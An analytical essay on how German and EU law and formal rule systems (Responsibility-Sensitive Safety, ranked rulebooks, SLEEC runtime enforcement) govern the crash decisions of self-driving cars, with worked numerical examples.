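The Ethics Commission tried to explain how the ban on offsetting fits with the permission to reduce injuries. It started from a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on the Aviation Security Act, which would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane. The court held that the state may not save some people by sacrificing innocent others, because this would reduce those sacrificed to instruments.

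The report then distinguishes cars from planes, because when engineers write a car's software, nobody knows who will be hurt. If a program that minimises the number of victims lowers every road user's risk equally, it was also in the eventual victims' interest before anyone could identify them. The report compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone from infection but harms a few people nobody can identify in advance.

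In the next paragraph, however, the Ethics Commission refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It classifies any killing or serious injury by an automated vehicle as a wrong, though the manufacturer would not be liable if it had done everything reasonable to reduce the risk, as with an airbag that kills someone. The Commission then adds that a different decision may be needed if several lives are already in imminent danger and the only aim is to save as many innocent people as possible. Its members could not agree on this and recommended further study. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) rightly calls this sequence confusing.

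To implement the exception for people "already" in danger, a programmer would need a default trajectory. If the default is to brake in the lane, five pedestrians ahead are already in danger and a man on the verge is not. If the car is halfway through a swerve towards the verge and the default is to complete it, the man is the one already in danger. A planner that selects a new trajectory several times a second has no natural default, so someone would have to define one.

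### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

Since July 2021, section 1e(2) no. 2 of the German Road Traffic Act has required a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions.

Under (a), the system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. To implement this, the programmer needs a scale of harm and a way to add it up across people, but the Act supplies neither. Suppose one trajectory has a 10 per cent chance of killing one person and another is certain to break two people's legs. Minimising deaths favours the second trajectory, while minimising the number of people injured favours the first, and either rule arguably reduces harm.

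Under (b), if the car cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must take their importance into account, with human life first. A legal interest is anything the law protects, such as life, health or property. The software therefore has to identify which interests each trajectory would damage. The clause is vaguer than Rule 7 because it puts life first but does not rank health against property.

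Under (c), if a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not add any weighting based on personal characteristics. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) prints the German wording, which refers to harm (*Schädigung*) in (b) but to endangerment (*Gefährdung*) in (c). Kirchmair's English version uses "harm" for both. A ban that concerned only harm would apply in a crash, but one that concerns endangerment could apply whenever every available trajectory puts someone's life at a little risk, which is most of the time on a busy road. It might then cover lane position and following distance as well.

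The Act doesn't define "personal characteristics" either. Kriebitz and colleagues, one of whom sat on the Ethics Commission, give the example of a car that must hit either a jaywalker or a pedestrian who is obeying the law. They doubt that obeying the law is a characteristic like age or ethnicity, but it is unclear whether the Act allows the car to steer towards the jaywalker. The legality of the Stanford proposal, that a car should resolve a conflict with the person who created the conflict, depends on the answer.

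Each manufacturer must make a binding declaration to the Federal Motor Transport Authority that its vehicle meets section 1e(2), according to Gesetze im Internet, the German government's online collection of statutes. The 2022 decree also requires a safety concept, a hazard analysis and a catalogue of test scenarios, according to the copy on the traffic-law site Verkehrslexikon. An authority can examine these documents, but the manufacturer has to choose its own definitions of harm and personal characteristics when it writes them.

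German courts have probably had few chances to supply better definitions. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, complains in its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the move from testing to regular operation has stalled in Germany.

### Passengers and everyone else

Under the 2022 decree, a car that can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people may not treat the protection of those people as less important. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule" because it responds to a Mercedes representative who said that the company's cars would put their owners' safety first.

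A programmer would have to estimate the risk to the people inside and outside the car separately. In a cost function, the rule limits two weights:

J = w_in × (risk to occupants) + w_out × (risk to outsiders), with w_out at least as large as w_in

Suppose the car can hit either a wall, with a risk of 0.2 to its one passenger, or a pedestrian, with a risk of 0.3 to the pedestrian. With equal weights, it hits the wall. If the manufacturer doubles w_in, which the decree forbids, the wall scores 0.4 and the car hits the pedestrian. The decree sets a minimum for w_out but no maximum, so the manufacturer could make w_out ten times w_in. The car would then drive its passenger into the wall to spare a pedestrian any risk above 0.02.

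The Ethics Commission would have objected to such a high weight. It considered a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead, where the only way to spare them is to drive over the cliff. The Commission rejected any duty on car users to sacrifice their own lives for others, and did not rank self-protection below the protection of innocent people in principle. Even with equal weights, a car will often direct a collision towards its passengers, because seat belts, airbags and the car's body make their injuries less severe.

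### The EU's crash clauses

The EU's rules are in Annex II to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. The regulation governs the approval of the automated driving system (ADS) in fully automated vehicles that drive within a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves. Paragraph 2.1.1 requires the ADS to brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and to minimise the risks to occupants and other road users. Three further paragraphs cover how the ADS distributes those risks.

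Paragraph 2.1.1.1 bans any weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It places the same requirement on a programmer as clause (c) of the German Act, and neither provision defines "personal characteristics". Paragraph 2.1.1.2 forbids the ADS to subordinate human life outside the vehicle to human life inside it. It limits the weights in the same way as the German decree, but applies even if the occupants' lives are not in danger.

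Paragraph 2.1.2 provides that the strategy for avoiding or mitigating a collision "should" take the vulnerability of the road users into account. The software would need to estimate how badly each person would be hurt, and the regulation gives no scale for this. The neighbouring paragraphs use "shall", so this one looks more like a recommendation, and an authority might find it hard to refuse approval only because a system doesn't follow it.

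The regulation also requires the vehicle to be free of "unreasonable risk", which it defines as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable service. Suppose human drivers on a route injure eight car occupants and two cyclists a year, and an automated fleet would injure two occupants and three cyclists. Total injuries fall from ten to five, so the fleet passes, even though it injures more cyclists. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns about this kind of shift in risk. He wrote it as a doctoral candidate in Hamburg and also works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz.

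In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation but left all of these paragraphs unchanged. The amendment's own "Annex II", easily confused with the one that contains the crash clauses, supplies the text of a new Annex V on automated valet parking, where a car parks itself. The other changes concern the scope for parking systems, three technical definitions, and how authorities assess compliance.

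The new annex adds a stricter rule for parking. A self-parking car may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in its path in the direction of driving. At that speed a car can nearly always stop, so legislators can require this. The crash clauses still apply to parking systems but should rarely matter there.

| | Ethics Commission | German Act and decree | EU regulation |
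|---|---|---|---|
| People and property | Property damage is preferable to injury | Human life comes first | Human life comes first |
| Personal characteristics | No distinction (examples include age and gender) | No weighting (no examples) | No weighting (no examples) |
| Number of victims | No offsetting, but reducing injuries may be justifiable | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Occupants and outsiders | Those who create the risk may not sacrifice others | Outsiders not subordinate | Outsiders not subordinate |
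| Vulnerability | Defensive driving with little risk to vulnerable road users | Not in the crash clauses | "Should" be taken into account |

### Five people or one

Suppose a car cannot stop in time and will hit five pedestrians if it brakes in its lane, or one if it steers away. German law bars the manufacturer from considering who these six people are. But the law firm CMS notes in *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* that the law does not explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments. Kirchmair reads the law the same way and finds no duty in it to save the larger group. He adds that the EU's instruction to "minimise" risks may or may not mean steering towards the one person, depending on how it is interpreted.

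Kriebitz and colleagues think the Act probably follows the constitutional court in rejecting offsetting, but they want a clear statement because companies lack the moral legitimacy to decide. Without one, two manufacturers could build cars that do opposite things in this crash and both declare compliance with section 1e.

The case against steering rests on Article 1(1) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, which makes human dignity inviolable. Most German legal scholars read this as a strict ban on offsetting lives. The ban draws largely on Immanuel Kant's idea that each person has a worth that nobody can add up or trade, so five people do not have a stronger claim to live than one. A law requiring the car to steer would make the state responsible for choosing the one person's death to save the others.

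The court's word "instrument" fits this case poorly, because the car does not use the one pedestrian to save the five, who would also survive if she weren't there. But the same is true of the passengers on a hijacked plane, and the court still protected them. Its judgment therefore seems to rest on a broader principle, that the state may not authorise killing innocent people even to save a larger number.

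Kirchmair starts instead from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights has held that a state must refrain from killing and must also take reasonable precautions against deadly risks it knows about, including on the roads. Kirchmair argues that a state can't avoid responsibility by having no rule. If it bans programs that favour the larger group, it lets people die whom the car could have saved, and if it leaves the matter open, manufacturers decide. Over many crashes, more people die if cars never steer or choose at random than if they save the larger group. Each of these policies therefore needs a justification too, and the duty to protect life counts in favour of saving more people.

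He admits that this does not settle the law. Article 2 lists when lethal force can be justified, such as in defence against unlawful violence, but none of the situations listed covers a car crash. He concludes that the article neither forbids nor requires steering towards the smaller group, and that only a ruling from the court could clarify this. The closest case he finds concerns the siege of a Moscow theatre, in which the court accepted the use of a dangerous gas against hostage-takers partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. But the gas was also meant to rescue the hostages, while steering towards a lone pedestrian does not help that pedestrian.

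Some of his supporting arguments are weaker. He points out that the law does count lives, since it punishes genocide differently from murder and limits civilian deaths in war by proportion. This shows that more deaths are worse, but supporters of the ban on offsetting can accept that and still deny that it permits anyone to choose a victim.

He also relies on surveys in which most people want cars to save the larger group. Hölzer found an apparent error in how a 2025 book by Norbert Paulo and Kirchmair uses this evidence. The book reports that 81.6 per cent of participants in one study still preferred to save more lives when they had the option of treating both groups equally. According to Hölzer, the study's supplementary data show that 81.6 per cent chose equal treatment and 17.9 per cent chose to save the larger group.

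### Not knowing the victims in advance

Kirchmair, like the Ethics Commission, thinks it matters that engineers choose the rule before anyone knows who the victims will be. He imagines all road users behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where people choose rules without knowing their own position. Suppose each of the six pedestrians is equally likely to be the one standing alone. Each then has a five in six chance of being hit if the car brakes in its lane, and a one in six chance if it steers. All six would choose steering in advance, including the one the car then hits.

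This result depends on everyone being equally likely to stand alone. Let p be the proportion of such crashes involving a particular person in which she is the one alone. Her chance of being hit is 1 − p if the car brakes and p if it steers, so steering lowers it by 1 − 2p. If p is one in six, steering lowers her chance from five in six to one in six. Someone who usually cycles alone might have a p of 0.8, and steering would raise his chance from 0.2 to 0.8. A rule that saves the larger group therefore moves risk from people who travel together to people who travel alone.

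The Ethics Commission accepted the argument only if the program reduces every road user's risk equally. That would require everyone to have the same p, so hardly any real program could meet the condition. Legislators could set a weaker condition, such as that nobody ends up worse off, but they would then have to decide what to compare the program with. Suppose the solitary cyclist's yearly chance of being killed is 10 in a million with human drivers, 4 in a million with automated cars that only brake, and 5 in a million with automated cars that save the larger group. The last program makes him safer than he is with human drivers, but less safe than he would be with cars that only brake.

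Not knowing who the victims will be is also not enough to distinguish cars from hijacked planes. Nobody knew who would be on a hijacked plane when parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, and the court still rejected the power to shoot one down.

Kirchmair also argues that road users all face a similar hazard, unlike the passengers on a plane and the spectators in a stadium below. The calculation with p weakens this point, since road users' shares of the hazard can differ a lot. He stresses, more persuasively, that shooting down a plane is certain to kill everyone aboard, whereas steering a car changes probabilities. If a person has a 20 per cent chance of dying when the car hits them, steering towards the one pedestrian reduces the expected number of deaths from 1 to 0.2, and that pedestrian will probably live. Governments already make decisions like this when they set speed limits or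 design junctions.

But Kirchmair goes further, suggesting that the duty to protect life may favour the larger group even when the smaller one is almost certain to die. The difference in probability then disappears, and his position directly conflicts with the German court's. His argument is strong for rules that spread moderate risks, but much weaker for a rule that sends a car at high speed into someone who was safe.

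Hölzer would have cars brake by default. He argues that section 1e allows a swerve only if its effects are foreseeable enough to show that it reduces harm, and a UN regulation on lane-keeping systems sets similar conditions. A braking default would be fairly easy to audit, and it would supply the default trajectory that the Ethics Commission's exception needs. But it does not avoid the choice between five and one. If the car can clearly see that the side lane holds one person, a rule against swerving means that the car hits the five.

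### A child's fragility

Under the EU regulation, planners should consider vulnerability but must not weight people by personal characteristics. A child may suffer worse injuries than an adult in the same collision, so a child's fragility could fall under either provision. Rule 9 lists age and physical constitution as personal features, while the EU regulation gives no examples of personal characteristics.

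Suppose a car has a 0.5 probability of hitting a child if it steers left and the same probability of hitting an adult if it steers right, and that the harm would be 0.6 for the child and 0.4 for the adult. The risks are 0.3 and 0.2, so a planner that minimises risk steers towards the adult. The child's age determines the outcome even though the planner gives the child's life no extra weight. If the programmer uses the average harm of 0.5 for both people, the risks are equal and age has no effect.

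Weighting by fragility differs from a preference for the young. It would protect a frail man of eighty at the expense of a healthy woman of thirty, so someone could reasonably accept it and still reject the idea that young lives are worth more. But the EU paragraph bans any weighting based on personal characteristics, whatever the reason, and that probably includes fragility caused by age.

The two paragraphs fit together best if vulnerability depends on how a person is travelling. Elsewhere in Annex II, the regulation gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users. A planner could then use one harm value for all pedestrians, another for all cyclists and a third for people in cars. This is also consistent with the difference between "shall" and "should". But the planner would not use information that could prevent some injuries. It is also unclear whether equipment counts,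 as in Goodall's case of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet.

The ban applies only when a risk to human life is unavoidable. Before that point, a car may slow down more for a child at the kerb than for an adult, because a child is more likely to run into the road. A programmer would therefore have to let the label "child" affect predictions and speed but not the choice of whom to hit. This is possible if separate parts of the software do the two jobs. An end-to-end network may have no point where a programmer can remove the label.

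Hölzer wrote in December 2025 that current systems could not reliably detect age, gender or social status, and could not always count the people in a scene. If so, developers could hardly have broken the ban on purpose, and the ban will matter more as perception improves. Even without any weighting, a car may brake later for a child than for an adult, because children are smaller and harder for sensors to detect. Developers can find and reduce this difference only if they label children in their training data and measure detection separately by body size. A developer who removed all information about age to comply with the ban could not tell whether the car was more dangerous to children.

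## Rules as hard limits and ranked priorities

German and EU law require a self-driving car to reduce harm, but neither provides a scale for measuring it. Engineers can do part of this without a scale by writing driving rules that do not weigh one person's injury against another's. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) consists of hard constraints on distance and braking. A rulebook ranks driving rules by priority. SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules list in near-ordinary English what a machine must do in particular circumstances, and a separate program enforces them while the machine runs.

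### A safe following distance

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017 as an industry-wide standard. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases RSS on five common-sense rules. Drivers should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on their right of way. They should take care where they can't see far, and they must avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another.

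The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum gap. It allows for a bad case, in which the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating, and the rear car then brakes only moderately. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops in time:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

- d is the smallest safe gap between the two cars (zero if the formula gives a negative number).
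- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b_r is the least braking the rear car must then apply.
- b_f is the hardest braking it must allow for from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at a = 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at b_r = 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at b_f = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it starts braking, then needs another 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres, which a car travelling at 20 m/s covers in about two seconds.

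The formula contains no estimate of harm, but its result depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. If the rear car commits to braking at 8 m/s², the required gap shrinks to 12.8 metres. If it must allow for the front car stopping instantly, the gap grows to 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine how much bad driving by others a car must allow for. Cautious values prevent more crashes, but very large gaps obstruct traffic.

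When the gap falls below d, the car must make what RSS calls a proper response. Its acceleration during the response time may not exceed a, and it must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. RSS has similar definitions for sideways distance, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. The planner can work out the limits for each nearby road user separately and obey the strictest. This works only because the duties chosen for RSS never contradict each other. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, that could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

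Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that nobody would collide if everyone responded properly. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof of this for movement along a lane.

### Blame as a measurable fact

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if they did not respond properly to the danger that came before it. This is a mathematical reading of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case, but an investigator could apply RSS to recorded speeds and distances. This would not require the planner's code, because RSS limits only how the car moves. RSS can therefore also be used to check a learned planner.

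If two road users can see each other and still collide, at least one of them must have broken the rules. When something blocks the view, there may be nobody to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car following another at a safe distance. The leading car swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, and the following car hits the stationary vehicle. The following car was entitled to assume that the leading car would brake in time, and the leading car was not part of the crash.

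*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS expresses its rules as equations of motion, so nobody can derive their logical consequences. It restates the rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

### When the safe distance has already gone

A car can lose its safe distance through no fault of its own, for instance when another driver cuts into the 40-metre gap. RSS then requires the car to avoid the collision if it can do so without breaching its duties to everyone else. It may not swerve into a cyclist to avoid a lorry, for example. Like the Stanford proposal, RSS does not let the car shift the danger from the person who created it to someone else.

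But a manoeuvre counts as evasive only if it prevents the collision altogether. If none can, the definitions do not require the car to make the collision less severe. In one of Mobileye's examples, the car is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who steps onto a zebra crossing against a red light when the car is already too close. Suppose the car is doing 50 km/h, she is 15 metres away, there is no room to steer, and the car responds after half a second. It hits her at about 29 km/h if it brakes at 8 m/s², and at about 41 km/h if it brakes at 4 m/s². Under RSS, the car is not to blame in either case, though the difference in speed may decide whether she survives.

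The EU regulation helps here because it requires the car to minimise risk, not just avoid blame. RSS also has no way to choose between two people when the car cannot avoid both.

### Rulebooks

The self-driving company nuTonomy, owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, used a method that still produces a decision when every option is bad. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) define each rule as a score for how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. No outcome is forbidden. An outcome includes the car's trajectory and the movements of everyone else in the scene.

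How a rule measures violations matters most when the car has to break it. If a speed-limit rule scores any speeding as 1, a car that must exceed a 45 km/h limit gets the same score at 46 km/h as at 90. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Since energy rises with the square of speed, the 41 km/h impact at the zebra crossing scores about twice as high as the 29 km/h one, so the car brakes as hard as it can.

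Designers then arrange the rules by priority in a pre-order, where one rule can outrank another, two rules can have equal rank, or two rules can be unranked relative to each other. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

When the rules are ranked in a single line from most to least important, they form a lexicographic order, as in Asimov's laws. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that weighted sums correspond to the case where all the rules have equal rank.

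### Passing a stopped van

Suppose a van has stopped half on the pavement, and its driver is standing in the road beside it, unloading. She takes up the lane as far as 1.8 metres from the kerb. The lane is 3.5 metres wide, so a 2-metre-wide car can't pass her without crossing the solid centre line. The opposite lane is empty. The planner has three trajectories and scores each against four rules:

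| Trajectory | Energy of impact with a person | Shortfall from 1.5 m clearance | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 s |
| Pass close to the driver | 0 | 0.6 m | 1.2 m | 0 |
| Pass wide of the driver | 0 | 0 | 1.8 m | 0 |

If the rules are ranked in the order of the columns, the car waits, because the close pass leaves less clearance and the wide pass crosses the line. If the van has broken down, the car could wait for hours. Ranking delay above crossing the line makes the wide pass the best choice. The car then commits a traffic violation to get past but still keeps clear of the driver.

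Ranking delay above the rule about solid lines creates an unwritten exception to that rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) makes this point about hierarchies in general, and notes that a system could later explain the violation as obedience to a more important rule. That explanation is only as good as the ranking, and in this rulebook the more important rule is that passengers should not have to wait.

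### Leaving two rules unranked

Now suppose the designers have not decided whether clearance or the solid line matters more. The close pass is worse on clearance, the wide pass is worse on the line, and they tie on the other two rules. The rulebook therefore cannot rank them, and it permits both. One manufacturer's cars could leave the van driver 0.9 metres and another's 1.5 metres, and an auditor with only the rulebook could not fault either company.

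Censi and colleagues consider this freedom useful. They want public regulations to set the priorities on safety and liability, and manufacturers to set the rest. A planner must still choose one trajectory, so developers must remove the ambiguity before the car drives.

Developers can rank a rule about clearance from other vehicles above or below a rule about staying in the lane. Censi and colleagues tried both rankings in the planner for nuTonomy's research car. With clearance first, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to give a stationary vehicle more room. With lane keeping first, the path stayed in the lane and passed closer to the vehicle.

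The developers can also give the rules equal rank and merge them into a weighted sum, which puts a small cost function inside a ranked system. If the penalty is A per metre of missing clearance and B per metre over the line, the close pass scores 0.6A + 1.2B and the wide pass scores 1.8B. The car then gives the van driver the full 1.5 metres only if A is greater than B.

Censi and colleagues prove that neither change can reverse a preference already in the rulebook, and that adding a new rule at the bottom can't either. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook and let each company extend it in these ways. An auditor would check that the company had made only permitted changes, and would not need to compare every pair of outcomes again. nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including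 one against scaring farm animals.

### Ranking collisions by fault

A rulebook can also include blame. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues gave the planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead. One was driving the wrong way in the car's lane, and the other was correctly in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid a collision.

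When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. The researchers then split the collision rule in two and prioritized avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault over avoiding those caused by others. With this ranking, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

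This ranking protects a driver who has done nothing wrong, which many people would consider fair. It also reduces the manufacturer's liability, and an auditor could not tell from the rule which of the two the company intended. Under a strict ranking, the car would even accept a fatal crash caused by someone else rather than scratch a bumper through its own fault.

### Tolerances for trivial violations

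The bumper example is another case of the problem with strict orderings over tiny risks. Designers can prevent it by building a tolerance into the measure of violation. The clearance rule for the van does this by ignoring any distance beyond 1.5 metres. A fault-based rule could similarly ignore contact below walking pace.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, assign each violation a level based on its size, then combine the levels into a single number in which the highest-ranked rule takes the leading digits. Their planner uses binary digits and levels of unequal width, but the idea is easier to follow in decimals.

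In the van example, suppose one step is 0.2 metres of missing clearance, 30 seconds of delay or 0.5 metres over the line, and only full steps count. With clearance ranked above delay, and delay above the line, waiting scores 0-3-0, the close pass 3-0-2 and the wide pass 0-0-3. Read as ordinary numbers, these are 30, 302 and 3, so the car chooses the wide pass, which has the lowest score. A pass that left the driver 1.4 metres would also score 0 for clearance, so the missing 10 centimetres would no longer outweigh delay and crossing the line. If the van were going to move in 20 seconds, waiting would score 0-0-0 and the car would wait.

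Each trajectory gets one score, so the result can't depend on the order in which the planner compares them, as it can when a rule treats any two nearby risks as tied. But a small difference can still change the decision if it crosses the boundary between two steps. For example, a shortfall of 19 centimetres is ignored, while one of 21 centimetres outranks any delay. An auditor therefore needs to know the step sizes as well as the ranking.

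### Rules about time

Many traffic rules concern a sequence of events. For example, a car that crosses the line to pass a van must return to its lane afterwards. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. Its operator "globally" requires a condition to hold at every moment of a period, and "eventually" requires it to hold at least once.

The language also measures how far a car violates a rule. Suppose the car's distance from the van driver at four successive moments is 3.0, 1.9, 0.9 and 2.2 metres, and the rule requires at least 1.5 metres "globally", meaning at every moment. The worst moment determines the score, which is 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6, a violation of 0.6 metres. For a rule with "eventually", the best moment determines the score.

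Halder and colleagues illustrate this with a broken-down vehicle and five possible trajectories. The lowest-ranked trajectory ends in a collision. Of those that avoid a collision, the one that makes the most progress never returns to its lane, so it ranks below a slightly slower one that does.

Scoring only the worst moment gives a car that comes too close for an instant the same score as one that stays too close for ten seconds. Halder and colleagues therefore propose a measure that combines distance and time. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) score violations of the rule that a car must stay on the road using the area of the car that is off it. Because this area stops growing once the whole car has left the road, they add the square of the car's distance from the road, so that 20 metres into a field counts as worse than 2 metres.

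### Experiments with ranked rules

Chang and colleagues wrote 19 driving rules in this way, mostly in temporal logic. Because 19 rules can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups, with safety-critical rules first and passenger comfort near or at the bottom. They then compared the rulebook with an existing set of human judgements about pairs of trajectories in 92 scenes. The rulebook matched the overall human preference in 80.9 per cent of pairs. This is a good result for rules not fitted to the data, since a typical individual agreed with the overall preference about 84 per cent of the time.

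The exact wording of a rule noticeably affected the results. For the rule that keeps the car on the correct side of the road, testing only the position of the car's centre instead of its whole outline changed the preferred trajectory in 69 pairs and the rule that decided the comparison in 171. An auditor who saw only the names and ranks of the rules could not have told the two versions apart.

Agreement rose to about 86 per cent when the researchers chose a separate ranking for each scene and kept only safety-critical rules fixed at the top. The gain is less impressive because they fitted these rankings to the same human judgements. Still, one scene shows that a measure of clearance alone can't capture responsibility for a problem. Several pedestrians walked close to the car, and the standard rulebook favoured changing lanes to restore the clearance, but most people wanted the car to hold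 its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, tested whether ranked rules improve driving. They work mainly at TORC Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck. Their research planner ranks rules in four tiers and makes a new plan ten times a second. It multiplies the square of each violation by 100 million for safety, 100,000 for traffic regulations, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency.

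In simulations of 150 scenes from Waymo's public data, the planner scored 93.6 per cent for compliance with safety and regulatory rules, compared with 93.7 per cent for the recorded human drivers and 91.8 and 91.5 per cent for two simpler planners. When the researchers gave all four tiers the same moderate weight, the planner scored 0.9 percentage points below the humans. When they raised every weight to 100 million, it scored 1.0 point below them. Ranking the tiers therefore helped slightly, but heavier penalties alone did not. The planner did worse than the humans on some individual rules, including speed limits and staying on the drivable surface, mainly in the hardest scenes.

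Widely spaced weights only approximate a ranking, because a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a small loss in a higher one. The weights do strongly favour safety. At any given moment, the planner penalises coming 5 millimetres inside its 3-metre collision buffer as much as driving 1 m/s over the speed limit. The researchers accept this limitation and do not claim that their planner guarantees the priorities. In return, the planner is fast enough to use, typically finding a trajectory in 28 milliseconds, whereas a strict ranking would require solving a separate problem for each tier.

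### Rules with exceptions

The designers of a rulebook have to score and rank every violation. Designers using SLEEC rules write a default action and list its exceptions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents nine such rules for a robot that looks after diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. If a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot must explain why they can't eat yet. If their glucose is low, it instead gives them an approved snack and informs the nurse.

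A rule for the stopped van could look like this:

> IF a stopped vehicle blocks the lane THEN wait behind it
> UNLESS it has blocked the lane for 30 seconds IN WHICH CASE pass it across the solid line
> UNLESS a person is standing beside it IN WHICH CASE pass at walking pace with 1.5 metres' clearance

The order of the exceptions matters because the program considers an exception only if all the earlier ones apply. If the two exceptions above were reversed, a car with nobody standing nearby would wait forever, because the program would never reach the 30-second exception. A car that had waited 30 seconds beside the van driver would pass her with no limit on speed or clearance.

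The care robot has a milder version of this problem. During exercise, it alerts the nurse to a patient's physical trouble only if the patient has done too few repetitions and the robot has already encouraged them to continue. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions and left severe problems to the robot's ordinary software.

### What the enforcer does

In runtime enforcement, a separate program checks a machine's behaviour against rules during operation and intervenes if necessary. De Sanctis and colleagues' enforcer turns sensor readings into conditions, such as whether the room is too warm, and evaluates the rules when a condition changes. If a rule applies, the enforcer works out the required action and sends it to the robot's task manager, which carries it out instead of what it had planned. Unlike Waymo's validation layer, which can block a bad trajectory,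 this enforcer orders a specific action.

The enforcer treats a rule's triggering condition as the warning, rather than predicting a violation, because the robot can still return to acceptable behaviour by carrying out the rule's action. If no rule covers the situation, or the robot fails to act, the enforcer can do nothing more. The robot must also be stable enough to change what it is doing safely, which a car that is already skidding may not be.

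The researchers ran 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions, and the enforcer selected the correct action in all of them. It took at most 104 milliseconds and 76.1 on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds, and the surrounding software and communication accounted for the rest, so better engineering could probably make the enforcer much faster.

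These tests used simulated sensor readings on a small wheeled robot, with the enforcer running on a separate workstation. They are good evidence that the program applies its rules as written when its information is correct. Like Asimov's First Law, the rules cannot represent probabilities, so a car's enforcer would need another way to handle uncertain detections.

### Readability, completeness and conflict

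SLEEC rules are the easiest to read. De Sanctis and colleagues showed theirs to four academic experts, who suggested corrections and an additional rule. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) models traffic rules in a restricted form of English and in the programming language Prolog, also with the aim of making exceptions and priorities intuitive. But a readable rule can easily mislead, as the van example shows. RSS is harder for a layperson to read, but every symbol stands for a physical quantity, so two engineers who use the same values will calculate the same gap. A rulebook's ranking is simple to read, but its measures of violation are often harder to follow and can change the outcome just as much.

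All three approaches leave gaps, with different consequences. RSS covers collisions but not solid lines, comfort or the severity of a crash. If a SLEEC rule is missing, the machine does what it would have done anyway. In a rulebook, a missing rule has the same effect as a violation score of 0, so the planner will sacrifice whatever the rule would have protected without penalty. Twelve of the 25 rules that Hajieghrary and colleagues used to score their planner had no corresponding term in the planner. The planner did well on some of them only because the situation rarely arose or another rule covered it.

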